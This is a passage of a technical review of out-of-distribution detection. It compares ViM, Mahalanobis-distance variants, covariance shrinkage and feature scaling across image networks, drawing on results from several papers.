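| OOD set | ConvNeXtV2-B, softmax (%) | ConvNeXtV2-B, ViM (%) | SwinV2-B, softmax (%) | SwinV2-B, ViM (%) |
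|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 60.1 | 47.7 | 63.8 | 75.7 |
| NINCO (near) | 41.4 | 26.9 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Textures (far) | 47.4 | 28.1 | 51.7 | 35.4 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 24.6 | 7.9 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 8.7 | 1.1 | 21.1 | 1.7 |

ViM improved detection on all three far sets with both networks, and it was almost perfect on iNaturalist. On the near sets, it improved detection with the ConvNeXt but made it worse with the SwinV2.

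Over the 44 ImageNet networks in that comparison, ViM had an average FPR95 of 41.9% on the five sets, slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance at 42.5% and much better than softmax confidence at 52.7%. On NINCO alone, ViM averaged 54.9%, the Mahalanobis distance 53.8% and softmax confidence 58.9%, so most of ViM's advantage over softmax confidence came from the other sets. Scaling the features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance gave better averages than ViM, with 34.9% on the five sets and 42.9% on NINCO. ViM was close to or better than this method on the EVA networks and some of the DeiT networks.

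*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tried to fix ViM's near-OOD weakness by adding a score called PLUS, based on a subspace of the features, to ViM and other existing detectors. In one comparison, PLUS raised ViM's average AUROC from 77.84% to 80.35% on the near sets, but only from 93.80% to 94.06% on the far sets. ViM's residual apparently leaves out some information that helps detect near-OOD inputs.

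### The training recipe

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, studied how training affects detection within one type of network. They tested 296 vision transformers that differed in pretraining data, strength of regularisation and image augmentation (random changes to the training images), and learning rate during the final training on ImageNet.

With ImageNet-21K pretraining, ViM brought the FPR95 on NINCO below 40% for some networks, and several of these also rejected nearly all of the synthetic images. On networks trained only on ImageNet, ViM lost its advantage over logit-based scores, which matches the effect of pretraining in the earlier NINCO tests. The Mahalanobis distance could still reach a lower FPR95 on NINCO than those scores.

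The Mahalanobis distance was very sensitive to the learning rate of the final training. For one pretrained network, tripling the rate raised the share of synthetic images it accepted from 0.0% to 48.1%, even though its FPR95 on NINCO rose only from 31.9% to 34.1%. ViM depended more on the combination of augmentation and dropout (switching off random features during training). Müller and Hein think this is because ViM also uses the logits. A network's ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of either problem.

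ViM failed on the networks in this study that started from CLIP. Feature-based methods commonly accepted more than 90% of the OOD images on those networks, and the largest logit was a better score. But CLIP pretraining can't be the whole cause. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, ViM beat softmax confidence by 8 to 10 points on two CLIP networks trained further on ImageNet alone. On a large CLIP network also trained on 12,000 ImageNet-21K classes, ViM reached an FPR95 of 24.5% on NINCO, lower even than the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance. The failure must depend on the further training that turns CLIP into a classifier, or on the particular CLIP model.

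### A comparison of 22 scores

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) asked which detectors suit which networks. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on pretrained ViTs, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet as the ID sets. They used CLIP features to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups. For each group they reported every score that was statistically indistinguishable from the best, which avoids overinterpreting small differences.

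On the ViTs, the plain residual and ViM were among the best scores for far-OOD inputs. Kernel PCA reconstruction error was best in the middle group for three of the four ID sets. No score was consistently best in the near group, though ViM and ordinary reconstruction error were both among the best. Across the ViT cases, the plain residual was the single best score 18% of the time and ViM 11%, so adding the logits did not always improve detection.

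On the VGG-13 networks, the residual and ViM rarely reached the leading group. Scores based on the logits did best on near-OOD inputs, while scores based on class means or class boundaries did best on far-OOD inputs. However, when the training method let the network abstain for a penalty, the residual and the Mahalanobis distance joined some of the leading groups for far-OOD inputs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse. One of their measures, the mismatch between the class means and the classifier's weight vectors, is zero under complete collapse. It was 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13 networks and 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViTs. Residual-based scores therefore did well where collapse was weak. We would expect the reverse if collapse helped these scores by removing ID variation from the residual.

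But the two groups of networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, and the NINCO results suggest that pretraining matters a great deal by itself. A pretrained network may keep features that its final classes don't need, and an unfamiliar image can activate them. Weak collapse could then be a sign of these leftover features rather than the reason the residual works.

In a further test, the collapse measures were a poor guide to ViM's performance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight such measures from the VGG-13 networks to train a model that recommends detectors. Its recommendations were good for ResNet-18 networks, but for the ViTs they were worse on average than a random list of the same length. The model recommended ViM for only 28% of the ViTs and the residual for 18%, because neither had often performed best on the VGG-13 networks.

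The pattern for near- and far-OOD inputs changed again when DINOv2 and CLIP were frozen and only a linear classifier was trained on top. Over all the ID sets combined, ViM was the best single choice for near-OOD inputs, and the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best for far-OOD inputs.

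## When are the smallest-variance directions only estimation noise?

The Mahalanobis distance divides by variances that the detector estimates. With too few training inputs, some of these estimates are much too small. A direction can then appear to have low variance by chance, and ordinary new inputs will seem unusual along it.

If we choose a direction in advance, we can estimate the variance along it from 200 Gaussian samples with a typical error of about 10% of the true variance, whether that variance is large or small. But the detector uses PCA to compute its directions from the same samples. PCA finds the direction along which the samples spread least, which tends to be one where they happen to lie unusually close together. As Ledoit and Péché (2009) describe in *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles*, the smallest estimated variances are too small and the largest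 are too large.

A slight error in an estimated direction also matters most when the variance along that direction is small. Suppose the true variance is 0.01 along one direction and 9 along another. If the estimated low-variance direction tilts towards the other by 1.8 degrees, the true variance along it is about 0.019, nearly twice the variance along the correct direction. The same tilt in the high-variance direction changes the variance from 9 to about 8.99.

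Errors in the estimated variances distort the Mahalanobis distance because it weights each direction by one divided by its estimated variance. If the estimate is a quarter of the true variance, the direction adds 4 to the average squared distance of a new ID input instead of 1. If the estimate is four times the true variance, the direction adds 0.25. The first error adds 3 and the second removes only 0.75, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel.

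### How many samples are enough?

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how far the estimates spread. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ samples, both large, the estimated variances lie between

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

When every direction has a true variance of 1, four samples per dimension give estimated variances from 0.25 to 2.25, so the Mahalanobis distance gives some directions up to four times their proper weight. The ranking of directions by estimated variance then reflects only sampling noise. Ledoit and Péché note that for Gaussian data with equal variances, the estimated directions are randomly oriented.

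The overweighted directions raise the average distance of new inputs. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, give the exact size of the effect for Gaussian samples:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\right] = \frac{n-1}{n-d-2}\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance and $\Sigma$ the true one. With perfect estimates, a new ID input would have an average squared distance of $d$. With estimated variances, the average grows by roughly the factor $1/(1-d/n)$, whatever the true variances are.

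| $d/n$ | Smallest estimate | Largest estimate | Highest overweighting | Growth in average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4 times | 1.33 times |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 12 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | 380 times | 10 times |

The limits on overweighting also hold when the true variances differ, because rescaling the features to equal variance leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

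Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet has almost 100 training images per feature, which puts it in the first row. Sampling error therefore can't explain the signal they found in its low-variance directions. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has over 600 training images per feature, so sampling error can't explain the failures of the Mahalanobis distance there either. By contrast, the defect detectors of Rippel and colleagues have fewer images of each product than features.

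Hartlap and colleagues remove the average bias by multiplying the inverse sample covariance by $(n-d-2)/(n-1)$. Cosmologists still use this correction, as *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) describes. It has limited use for OOD detection because it multiplies every distance by the same constant, without changing the ranking of inputs or the relative weights of the directions.

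### False alarms on good products

Rippel and colleagues tested whether they could use the Gaussian model to set a detection threshold without any defective examples. If the features are Gaussian and the covariance is correct, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a good item follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The threshold can then be read from that distribution for any chosen rate of false alarms, meaning good items flagged as defective.

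In Rippel and colleagues' first attempt, the detector had a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.3% but flagged 99.8% of the good items when it used EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network they tried. They then enlarged the training sets with 100 rounds of randomly altered copies, which gave the results below.

| Network and directions kept | False alarms at nominal 31.7% (%) | False alarms at nominal 0.3% (%) | Defects caught at nominal 0.3% (%) | AUROC (%) |
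|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0, without the last 1% of variance | 17.9 | 5.8 | 66.1 | 90.3 |
| B0, all | 30.4 | 13.5 | 80.2 | 93.2 |
| B0, only the last 1% of variance | 47.4 | 18.9 | 83.2 | 93.7 |
| B4, all | 66.1 | 44.7 | 95.9 | 97.1 |

The low-variance directions raised the number of false alarms, as we would expect if their estimated variances were too small. They also helped catch more defects. The larger B4 network had the best AUROC and by far the worst false-alarm rate.

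In the first row, the detector raised too few false alarms at the loose threshold and far too many at the strict one. Underestimated variances would have raised both rates, so they cannot be the only problem. The pattern suggests that the features have heavier tails than a Gaussian, with most good items fairly close to the mean and a few very far away.

Altered copies of one screw also add less information than images of the same number of different screws. Rippel and colleagues used Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which corrects the covariance less when the sample is larger. Because it counts each copy as an independent sample, it probably corrected too little here.

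AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its threshold is useless. Suppose there are 100 features and 200 training images. The chi-square threshold for a 0.3% false-alarm rate is about 143, but new good items have an average squared distance of about 200, so most of them will set off the alarm. If defective items average 400, a threshold of 300 may still separate the two groups easily. Likewise, a direction whose variance is badly underestimated can be useful if defective items deviate along it much more than good ones do. This is consistent with the high AUROC of negated PCA.

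### Shrinking the covariance

Shrinkage blends the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\bar\lambda\, I, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}.$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average estimated variance, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, but each variance moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the average. The Ledoit-Wolf method (2004) estimates the $\rho$ that minimises the expected squared difference between the shrunk covariance matrix and the true one.

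Even a small $\rho$ can greatly affect the low-variance directions. The table uses $\rho = 0.01$ and four variances that average about 2.5.

| Estimated variance | Shrunk variance | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.94 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 100 | 29 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 10,000 | 40 |

Shrinkage corrects a serious error if the last variance is a fluke, but if the variance is accurate, it removes most of the signal. An offset of five standard deviations along that direction then adds 0.1 to the squared distance instead of 25. Shrinkage also gives the last two directions similar weights, so within the residual the score behaves much like reconstruction error.

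The Ledoit-Wolf criterion is not very sensitive to this loss. An error of 0.025 in the smallest variance cuts the weight 250-fold but barely changes the squared difference between the matrices. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, add that shrinking every variance by the same fraction hardly helps when the true variances differ widely or there are many samples per dimension. They developed a version that corrects each variance by its own amount. For uses that need the inverse matrix, such as the Mahalanobis distance, they recommend correcting the inverse variances directly, which gave markedly better results in their simulations.

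*Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions* (2025) applies nonlinear shrinkage to anomaly detection. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) derives the best correction for data with signal in only a few directions and noise in the rest. That assumption would suit a detector badly if OOD inputs stand out in the directions assumed to be noise.

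### When shrinkage helps

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate worsens detection, separately from the effect of poor features. They wanted a chatbot to recognise requests outside its known categories after seeing only a few examples from each category. They trained the language model RoBERTa on five sentences per category and took 768 features from its last hidden layer.

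The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 84.98% when the covariance was estimated from the same 60 sentences, and 98.92% when it was estimated from about 30,000. The network was the same in both cases, so the features already contained the signal, but 60 sentences were too few to estimate the covariance well. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences.

The next table compares ways of estimating the covariance from the few available sentences. The "diagonal" version keeps each feature's variance and ignores all correlations.

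| Dataset | Sentences | Plain AUROC (%) | Diagonal AUROC (%) | Ledoit-Wolf AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad categories | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.93 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.33 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.76 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 95.73 | 96.00 |

In the smallest samples, shrinkage helps mainly by restoring directions that the plain detector ignores, rather than by reducing overweighting. Sixty sentences span at most 59 dimensions around their mean, so the plain covariance has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives zero weight to the other 709 directions, in which the training sentences do not vary. Shrinkage gives these directions a positive variance, so they count toward the score. Hartlap and colleagues advise strongly against the pseudo-inverse in this situation, because its bias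 depends on the unknown true covariance.

With 60 sentences or fewer, the diagonal version did about as well as Ledoit-Wolf, so the detector gained little from correlations it could not estimate. In the defect tests, by contrast, most of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage came from accounting for correlations. With 1,500 sentences, about two per feature, the plain estimate did as well as any other. Some of its weights could be 12 times too large at that ratio, but this hardly worsened the ranking.

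Shrinkage can also improve detection when sampling error is negligible. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, moved the covariance of ResNet-50 features on ImageNet towards the identity matrix in steps. At each step, the Gaussian model fitted the ID data worse but detected OOD inputs better. With so many training images, the estimates of the small variances must have been accurate, so the low-variance directions were real but did not help to detect those OOD inputs.

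*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar effect with 77 numbers that describe how a transformer's output changes when parts of it are switched off. In the cases analysed, 86% to 94% of the average difference between ID and OOD inputs lay in the 10% of directions with the most variance. Making the Mahalanobis distance more like Euclidean distance improved AUROC in most settings, by up to 8 points, but slightly lowered it in a minority.

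### Adding a constant or dropping directions

Adding a constant $\gamma$ to every variance ranks inputs exactly as shrinkage does when $\gamma = \rho\bar\lambda/(1-\rho)$, since the two matrices then differ only by a constant factor. The two methods differ in how people choose the constant. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), for instance, adds $10^{-6}$ after Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage only to ensure the matrix is invertible. The effect of such a constant depends on the units of the features. If a network produces features a thousand times smaller, their variances are a million times smaller, and the same constant may be much larger than they are.

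Truncation removes the low-variance directions altogether, as in the reduced-rank distance of *ReMaD* (2026). This is the surest way to remove their estimation noise, but it also removes all of their signal. In the B0 results above, dropping the last 1% of the variance cut false alarms from 13.5% to 5.8%, but it also cut the share of defects caught from 80.2% to 66.1%.

Li and colleagues tested how much choosing the right directions could improve a detector. They ran PCA on ID and OOD features together and kept whichever of 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions gave the best AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by over 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But the method used OOD data, which a cutoff based on ID variance alone doesn't use, and directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

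### Changing the covariance for each input

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* addresses a different source of error. A few unusual training images can inflate the variance along some directions, which makes the detector less sensitive along them no matter how large the training set is. The method scales every feature vector to length 1 and projects the new input's vector onto the residual space to get $v$. It then subtracts $vv^\top$ from the tied covariance before computing the distance to each class mean.

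A standard formula for the inverse shows what this does to the squared distance:

$$(x-\mu_c)^\top(\Sigma-vv^\top)^{-1}(x-\mu_c) = d_c(x) - \frac{\left(v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)\right)^2}{p-1}, \qquad p = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

The subtraction makes the distance more sensitive along $v$, as the paper intends, if $p$ is below 1. But in the paper's ImageNet measurements, $p$ was far above 1, and the last term then makes the distance smaller. When $p$ is large, this term removes almost everything that $v$ contributes. The method therefore seems to work by discounting the input's own residual direction, which is closer to truncation than to increasing sensitivity along $v$.

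The table gives averages over six OOD sets for networks that classify ImageNet.

| Network | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | Calibrated AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis FPR95 (%) | Calibrated FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.36 | 87.43 | 80.63 | 51.77 |
| DeiT | 83.98 | 84.97 | 73.86 | 68.29 |
| SwinV2 | 87.86 | 88.10 | 52.07 | 51.89 |
| ViT | 94.27 | 94.27 | 27.11 | 26.94 |

Only the ResNet-50 improved greatly. Most of its gain came from using a Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1, which reached an AUROC of 82.49% with no adjustment for each input. Adjusting for each input added the remaining 5 points, but only when the adjustment was confined to the residual space. Without that restriction, AUROC was 81.88%.

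### Checking a fitted detector

One can check whether the estimated variances are too small by averaging $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ over held-out ID inputs for each principal direction. An average near 1 means that the estimate is about right, and an average of 4 means that it is four times too small. Training inputs can't be used for this check, because without shrinkage their average is always 1 in every direction. When there are fewer training inputs than features, the pseudo-inverse even puts all of them at the same distance from their mean.

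The total over all directions should be close to $d/(1-d/n)$. If it is much larger, the detector has a problem that more samples may not solve. For example, the network may place its training images closer to their class means than it places new images, or the held-out images may come from a slightly different source. The held-out images should therefore be new to the network as well as to the covariance estimate.

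Refitting the detector on half of the training data also helps. If the scores of held-out inputs change a lot, the estimate is not yet stable. These checks identify unreliable variances, but the ResNet-50 experiment by Li and colleagues shows that even a reliable low-variance direction may be useless for detection. Testing whether a direction is useful requires examples of OOD inputs.

Held-out ID inputs are also a safer basis for the threshold than the chi-square formula, because their distances already include the effects of estimation error and heavy tails. But setting a strict threshold this way requires many held-out inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, fewer than one of 240 held-out images of a product would be expected to exceed the threshold.

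## Does the pattern hold for modern pretrained models?

Kamoi and Kobayashi drew their conclusion from a small network trained on its own ID data. Many detectors now use features from much larger networks that learned from other data. Janiak and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested 22 such networks, all vision transformers. Some had learned from labelled images, others from unlabelled or captioned images. ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, was the ID set throughout, and many of the networks had been fine-tuned on it. The near-OOD sets were NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far-OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

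The average FPR95 of the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance varied widely across networks, from 25.3% on a large ViT to 56.5% on an EVA02 trained on ImageNet-21K. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of FPR95. A BEiTv2 with 85.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 40.2%, while a ViT with 78.5% accuracy had 35.7%.

### The first directions against the last

To find out which directions carry the signal, Janiak and colleagues ranked the principal directions by variance and recomputed FPR95 using only the first $K$ directions, then only the last $K$, for increasing $K$. At each $K$, both scores add up the same number of terms, so this test avoids the main weakness of the 2020 comparison between 503 directions and nine.

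The results varied by network. On a ViT trained only on ImageNet-21K, the best FPR95 came mainly from the low-variance end of the spectrum, as the 2020 result suggests. Some other networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the spectrum.

The full Mahalanobis distance also had some of its worst results on the ViT, with an average FPR95 of 53.2%. The distance can therefore be a poor detector even in a network where low-variance directions dominate detection.

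Janiak and colleagues also measured the separation along each direction, which is the gap between the OOD and ID averages of $y_i^2/\lambda_i$. Larger separation did not always mean better detection. A BEiTv2 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had larger separation along many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but its FPR95 on NINCO was slightly worse, at 50.6% compared with 47.5%.

This can happen because separation measures only the difference between average scores, whereas FPR95 also depends on how widely the scores spread. Suppose OOD inputs have squared distances 300 higher than ID inputs on average, and both groups have Gaussian scores with the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 50, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts almost no OOD inputs. If it is 300, the threshold accepts about 74% of OOD inputs.

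Low-variance directions can themselves cause a wide spread. Janiak and colleagues write the squared distance as a product of two factors:

$$d_c(x)=\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the offset's squared length that lies along direction $i$. The first factor is the squared length of the offset, and the second is the average weight that the detector gives it. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and another 0.001. If 1% of the squared length lies along the second direction, the average weight is $0.99 + 10 = 10.99$. If 2% lies along it, the weight is 20.98. The squared distance nearly doubles, although the offset is no longer than before. Small differences of this kind between ID inputs spread out their scores and push the threshold up.

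In most of Janiak and colleagues' measurements, ID inputs with longer offsets tended to have smaller average weights, which partly evened out the scores. They also rotated the offsets at random, which preserves the lengths but changes the shares $p_i$. As the formula implies, this changed the spread of the weights but not of the lengths. The experiment confirms how the score works, but it doesn't test whether a narrower spread improves detection.

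### What the three distances respond to

For each version of the distance, Janiak and colleagues then tested whether detection performance correlated across the networks with more than a dozen measures of the ID features, such as their total variance and how quickly the variances decline.

The performance of the relative distance, which subtracts the marginal distance from the class-conditional one, correlated most strongly with the spread within classes. The marginal distance's performance correlated mainly with the overall covariance and the spread between class means. The correlations for the class-conditional distance fell in between. This roughly matches the formulas, since the marginal distance uses a covariance that mixes both kinds of spread, while the relative distance cancels much of what the other two have in common.

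The relative distance had a lower average FPR95 than the class-conditional distance on 15 of the 22 networks. The table shows some of the largest differences and some exceptions.

| Network | Class-conditional FPR95 (%) | Relative FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K only | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K | 56.5 | 36.7 |
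| EVA02, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images | 33.8 | 41.4 |

The subtraction helped most on networks that were trained on ImageNet-21K and not then fine-tuned on the 1,000 ID classes. These networks have features for thousands of other kinds of object, which may add noise to both the full distance and the marginal distance that the subtraction then removes. But DINOv2 was not fine-tuned on the ID classes either, and the subtraction made its results worse by almost 8 points.

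The first row is consistent with the finding that low-variance directions dominate on the same ViT, because a direction can vary little within each class and still separate the class means.

### Predicting performance from the ID features

Two of the measures, multiplied together, predicted much of the variation between networks. The first is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, which describes how many directions the features explore in the neighbourhood of a point. In a space with $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by $2^m$. Janiak and colleagues estimated $m$ at each point from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to its $k=50$ nearest neighbours,

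$$m(x)=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},$$

and averaged over the dataset. If most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the last one, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimated dimension is high.

The second measure is the slope $s$ of a line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, ranked from largest to smallest. With 768 directions, the largest variance is about 2,100 times the smallest if the slope is −0.01, and about 46 times if it is −0.005.

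The predictor is $m|s|$, the local dimension times the absolute value of the slope. A local dimension of 10 with a slope of −0.01 therefore gives the same value, 0.1, as a local dimension of 20 with a slope of −0.005. Networks with lower values tended to have a lower FPR95, and Janiak and colleagues report a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.85. The true correlation is probably somewhat weaker, because they found the predictor by comparing many measures on a small number of networks.

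For a given local dimension, networks with flatter spectra tended to detect out-of-distribution inputs better. This fits poorly with a simple version of the low-variance hypothesis, in which very small variances make unfamiliar inputs stand out. A steep spectrum also gives the smallest-variance directions extreme weights, which may add more noise than signal on many networks.

Janiak and colleagues explain the product as a trade-off. They argue that detection requires very compact classes when the features vary in few directions locally, but works with looser classes when they vary in many. But they also treat a steep spectrum as a sign of compact classes, so a network with a low local dimension should benefit from a steeper spectrum. The predictor instead favours a flatter spectrum at every local dimension. The correlation may be useful even if this explanation is wrong.

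### Changing the length of the feature vectors

Differences in feature length can hide the signal in all directions. If a feature vector becomes 10% longer and the class mean contributes little to the offsets, every squared offset grows by 21%. With 768 directions, an average squared distance of 768 rises to about 929. That is a rise of about four standard deviations under a Gaussian model, where the standard deviation is 39. Adding more directions doesn't average this error out, because it has the same sign in all of them. A shorter vector lowers every squared offset, so OOD inputs with short feature vectors can escape detection.

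Müller and Hein confirmed this effect by changing the lengths of OOD feature vectors, which became easier to detect when lengthened and harder to detect when shortened. Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length 1 before estimating the means and the covariance. On a SwinV2, this cut the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also cut the average squared mismatch between the class variances and the pooled variance by more than half.

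Scaling improved the average FPR95 on 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks tested. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts, and scaling raised FPR95 from 21.0% to 23.9% on the larger one. Poor performance of the full distance is therefore weak evidence about which directions contain signal, because differences in feature length may be masking it.

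Janiak and colleagues generalised this step to radial scaling, which divides each feature vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(x)=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

A vector of length $\lVert x\rVert$ then has length $\lVert x\rVert^{1-\beta}$ and the same direction. With $\beta=0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta=1$ every vector has length 1. With $\beta=0.5$, lengths of 10 and 20 become 3.2 and 4.5, so some of the difference remains. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates the difference. The detector then estimates the class means and the covariance from the scaled features, so the principal directions and their variances also change.

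The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD sets. To choose it without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ for a range of $\beta$ values between −2 and 2. They leave out the two end values and pick the $\beta$ at which $m|s|$ differs most from its average at those two ends.

On most networks this rule picks the highest value of $m|s|$, although networks with lower values detect better. Janiak and colleagues note that a correlation across networks need not hold within one network. But then the correlation doesn't justify the rule either, so the rule has to be judged by its results. The table gives average FPR95. The first 12 networks were all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

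| Score | 12 networks, five OOD sets (%) | 21 networks, five OOD sets (%) | 21 networks, NINCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 38.2 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Mahalanobis, unscaled | 37.2 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | 36.0 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Mahalanobis, chosen $\beta$ | 35.3 | 37.2 | 44.5 |
| Relative, unscaled | 37.2 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Relative, length 1 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 42.1 |
| Relative, chosen $\beta$ | 35.8 | 37.3 | 41.8 |

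Choosing $\beta$ improved on scaling to length 1 by less than a point in every column. On the 12 networks, the Mahalanobis distance gained 1.2 points on the near-OOD sets and 0.4 on the far ones. Choosing $\beta$ helped most where scaling to length 1 made detection worse. On the ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, scaling to length 1 raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 35.8%. But choosing $\beta$ can also make detection worse, as on a large EVA02, where FPR95 rose from 37.0% without scaling to 40.2%.

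Radial scaling beat ViM by 2.9 points on the 12 networks but by only half a point on all 21. ViM had the lowest average FPR95 on six of the 21, including DINOv2, where it reached 28.9% compared with 33.8% for the Mahalanobis distance with the chosen $\beta$. But on NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance was 7 points better than ViM on average. ViM's unweighted residual and its use of the logits therefore still help on some networks, mostly for far-OOD inputs.

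Normalisation can also remove useful signal. The final normalisation layer of a transformer rescales each feature vector, and *MaRS* compared detectors on features taken before and after this layer. The layer helped detectors that work directly on the features, including Mahalanobis++, but harmed the *MaRS* score, which divides the residuals of an autoencoder by their variances. The paper attributes the harm to the layer making the variances more alike, which weakens the low-variance directions that the score depends on.

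### Discarding the low-variance directions

*ReMaD* (October 2026) recommends dropping the feature directions with the least variance, the opposite of what the low-variance hypothesis suggests. It adapts a pretrained network to a new task without further training, using a reduced-rank distance that otherwise keeps the class means and tied covariance of the usual detector. *ReMaD* argues that images from one task use only part of the feature space, and that dividing by the near-zero variances of the unused directions magnifies noise.

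The rule for the cut needs no OOD data. It finds the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance within classes. If the variance along the last of these directions is more than 1% of the largest variance, the detector stops there. Otherwise it adds directions until they hold 99% of the variance within classes. For example, if the largest variance is 9, the cutoff is 0.09, so the detector stops at 95% if the last direction's variance is 0.2 and continues to 99% if it is 0.05.

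The rule is meant to discard more directions when the variances decline slowly. The first directions it discards then have variances of at least about 1% of the largest, which is not near zero. So the idea that the discarded directions are unused doesn't fully explain why the rule removes them.

The experiments used the original CLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2, three networks trained on images with captions. The ID sets were ImageNet-1K, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MIDOG, which contains microscope images of breast cancer tissue. MIDOG's images were unfamiliar to the networks, which got only 22% to 31% right when sorting them into three classes by comparing them with captions. The table gives AUROC in percent for the full and reduced Mahalanobis distances.

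| ID set and OOD group | CLIP, full | CLIP, reduced | SigLIP2, full | SigLIP2, reduced | MetaCLIP2, full | MetaCLIP2, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, near | 64.02 | 65.75 | 70.55 | 73.62 | 73.93 | 75.94 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 77.35 | 82.49 | 85.57 | 90.51 | 82.83 | 90.64 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 91.44 | 92.09 | 92.87 | 93.16 | 92.26 | 93.20 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 99.65 | 99.72 | 99.24 | 99.39 | 99.75 | 99.94 |
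| CIFAR-100, near | 85.91 | 86.68 | 86.74 | 87.37 | 84.02 | 84.80 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 98.60 | 98.29 | 95.44 | 95.60 | 99.49 | 99.74 |
| MIDOG, near | 88.12 | 88.72 | 80.75 | 81.77 | 87.80 | 88.09 |
| MIDOG, far | 99.96 | 100.00 | 99.42 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The reduced distance beat both the full distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of the 24 averages. It lost slightly on CIFAR-100 with CLIP and tied at 100% on MIDOG with MetaCLIP2. Euclidean distance usually scored much lower, for example 49.95% on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet with CLIP.

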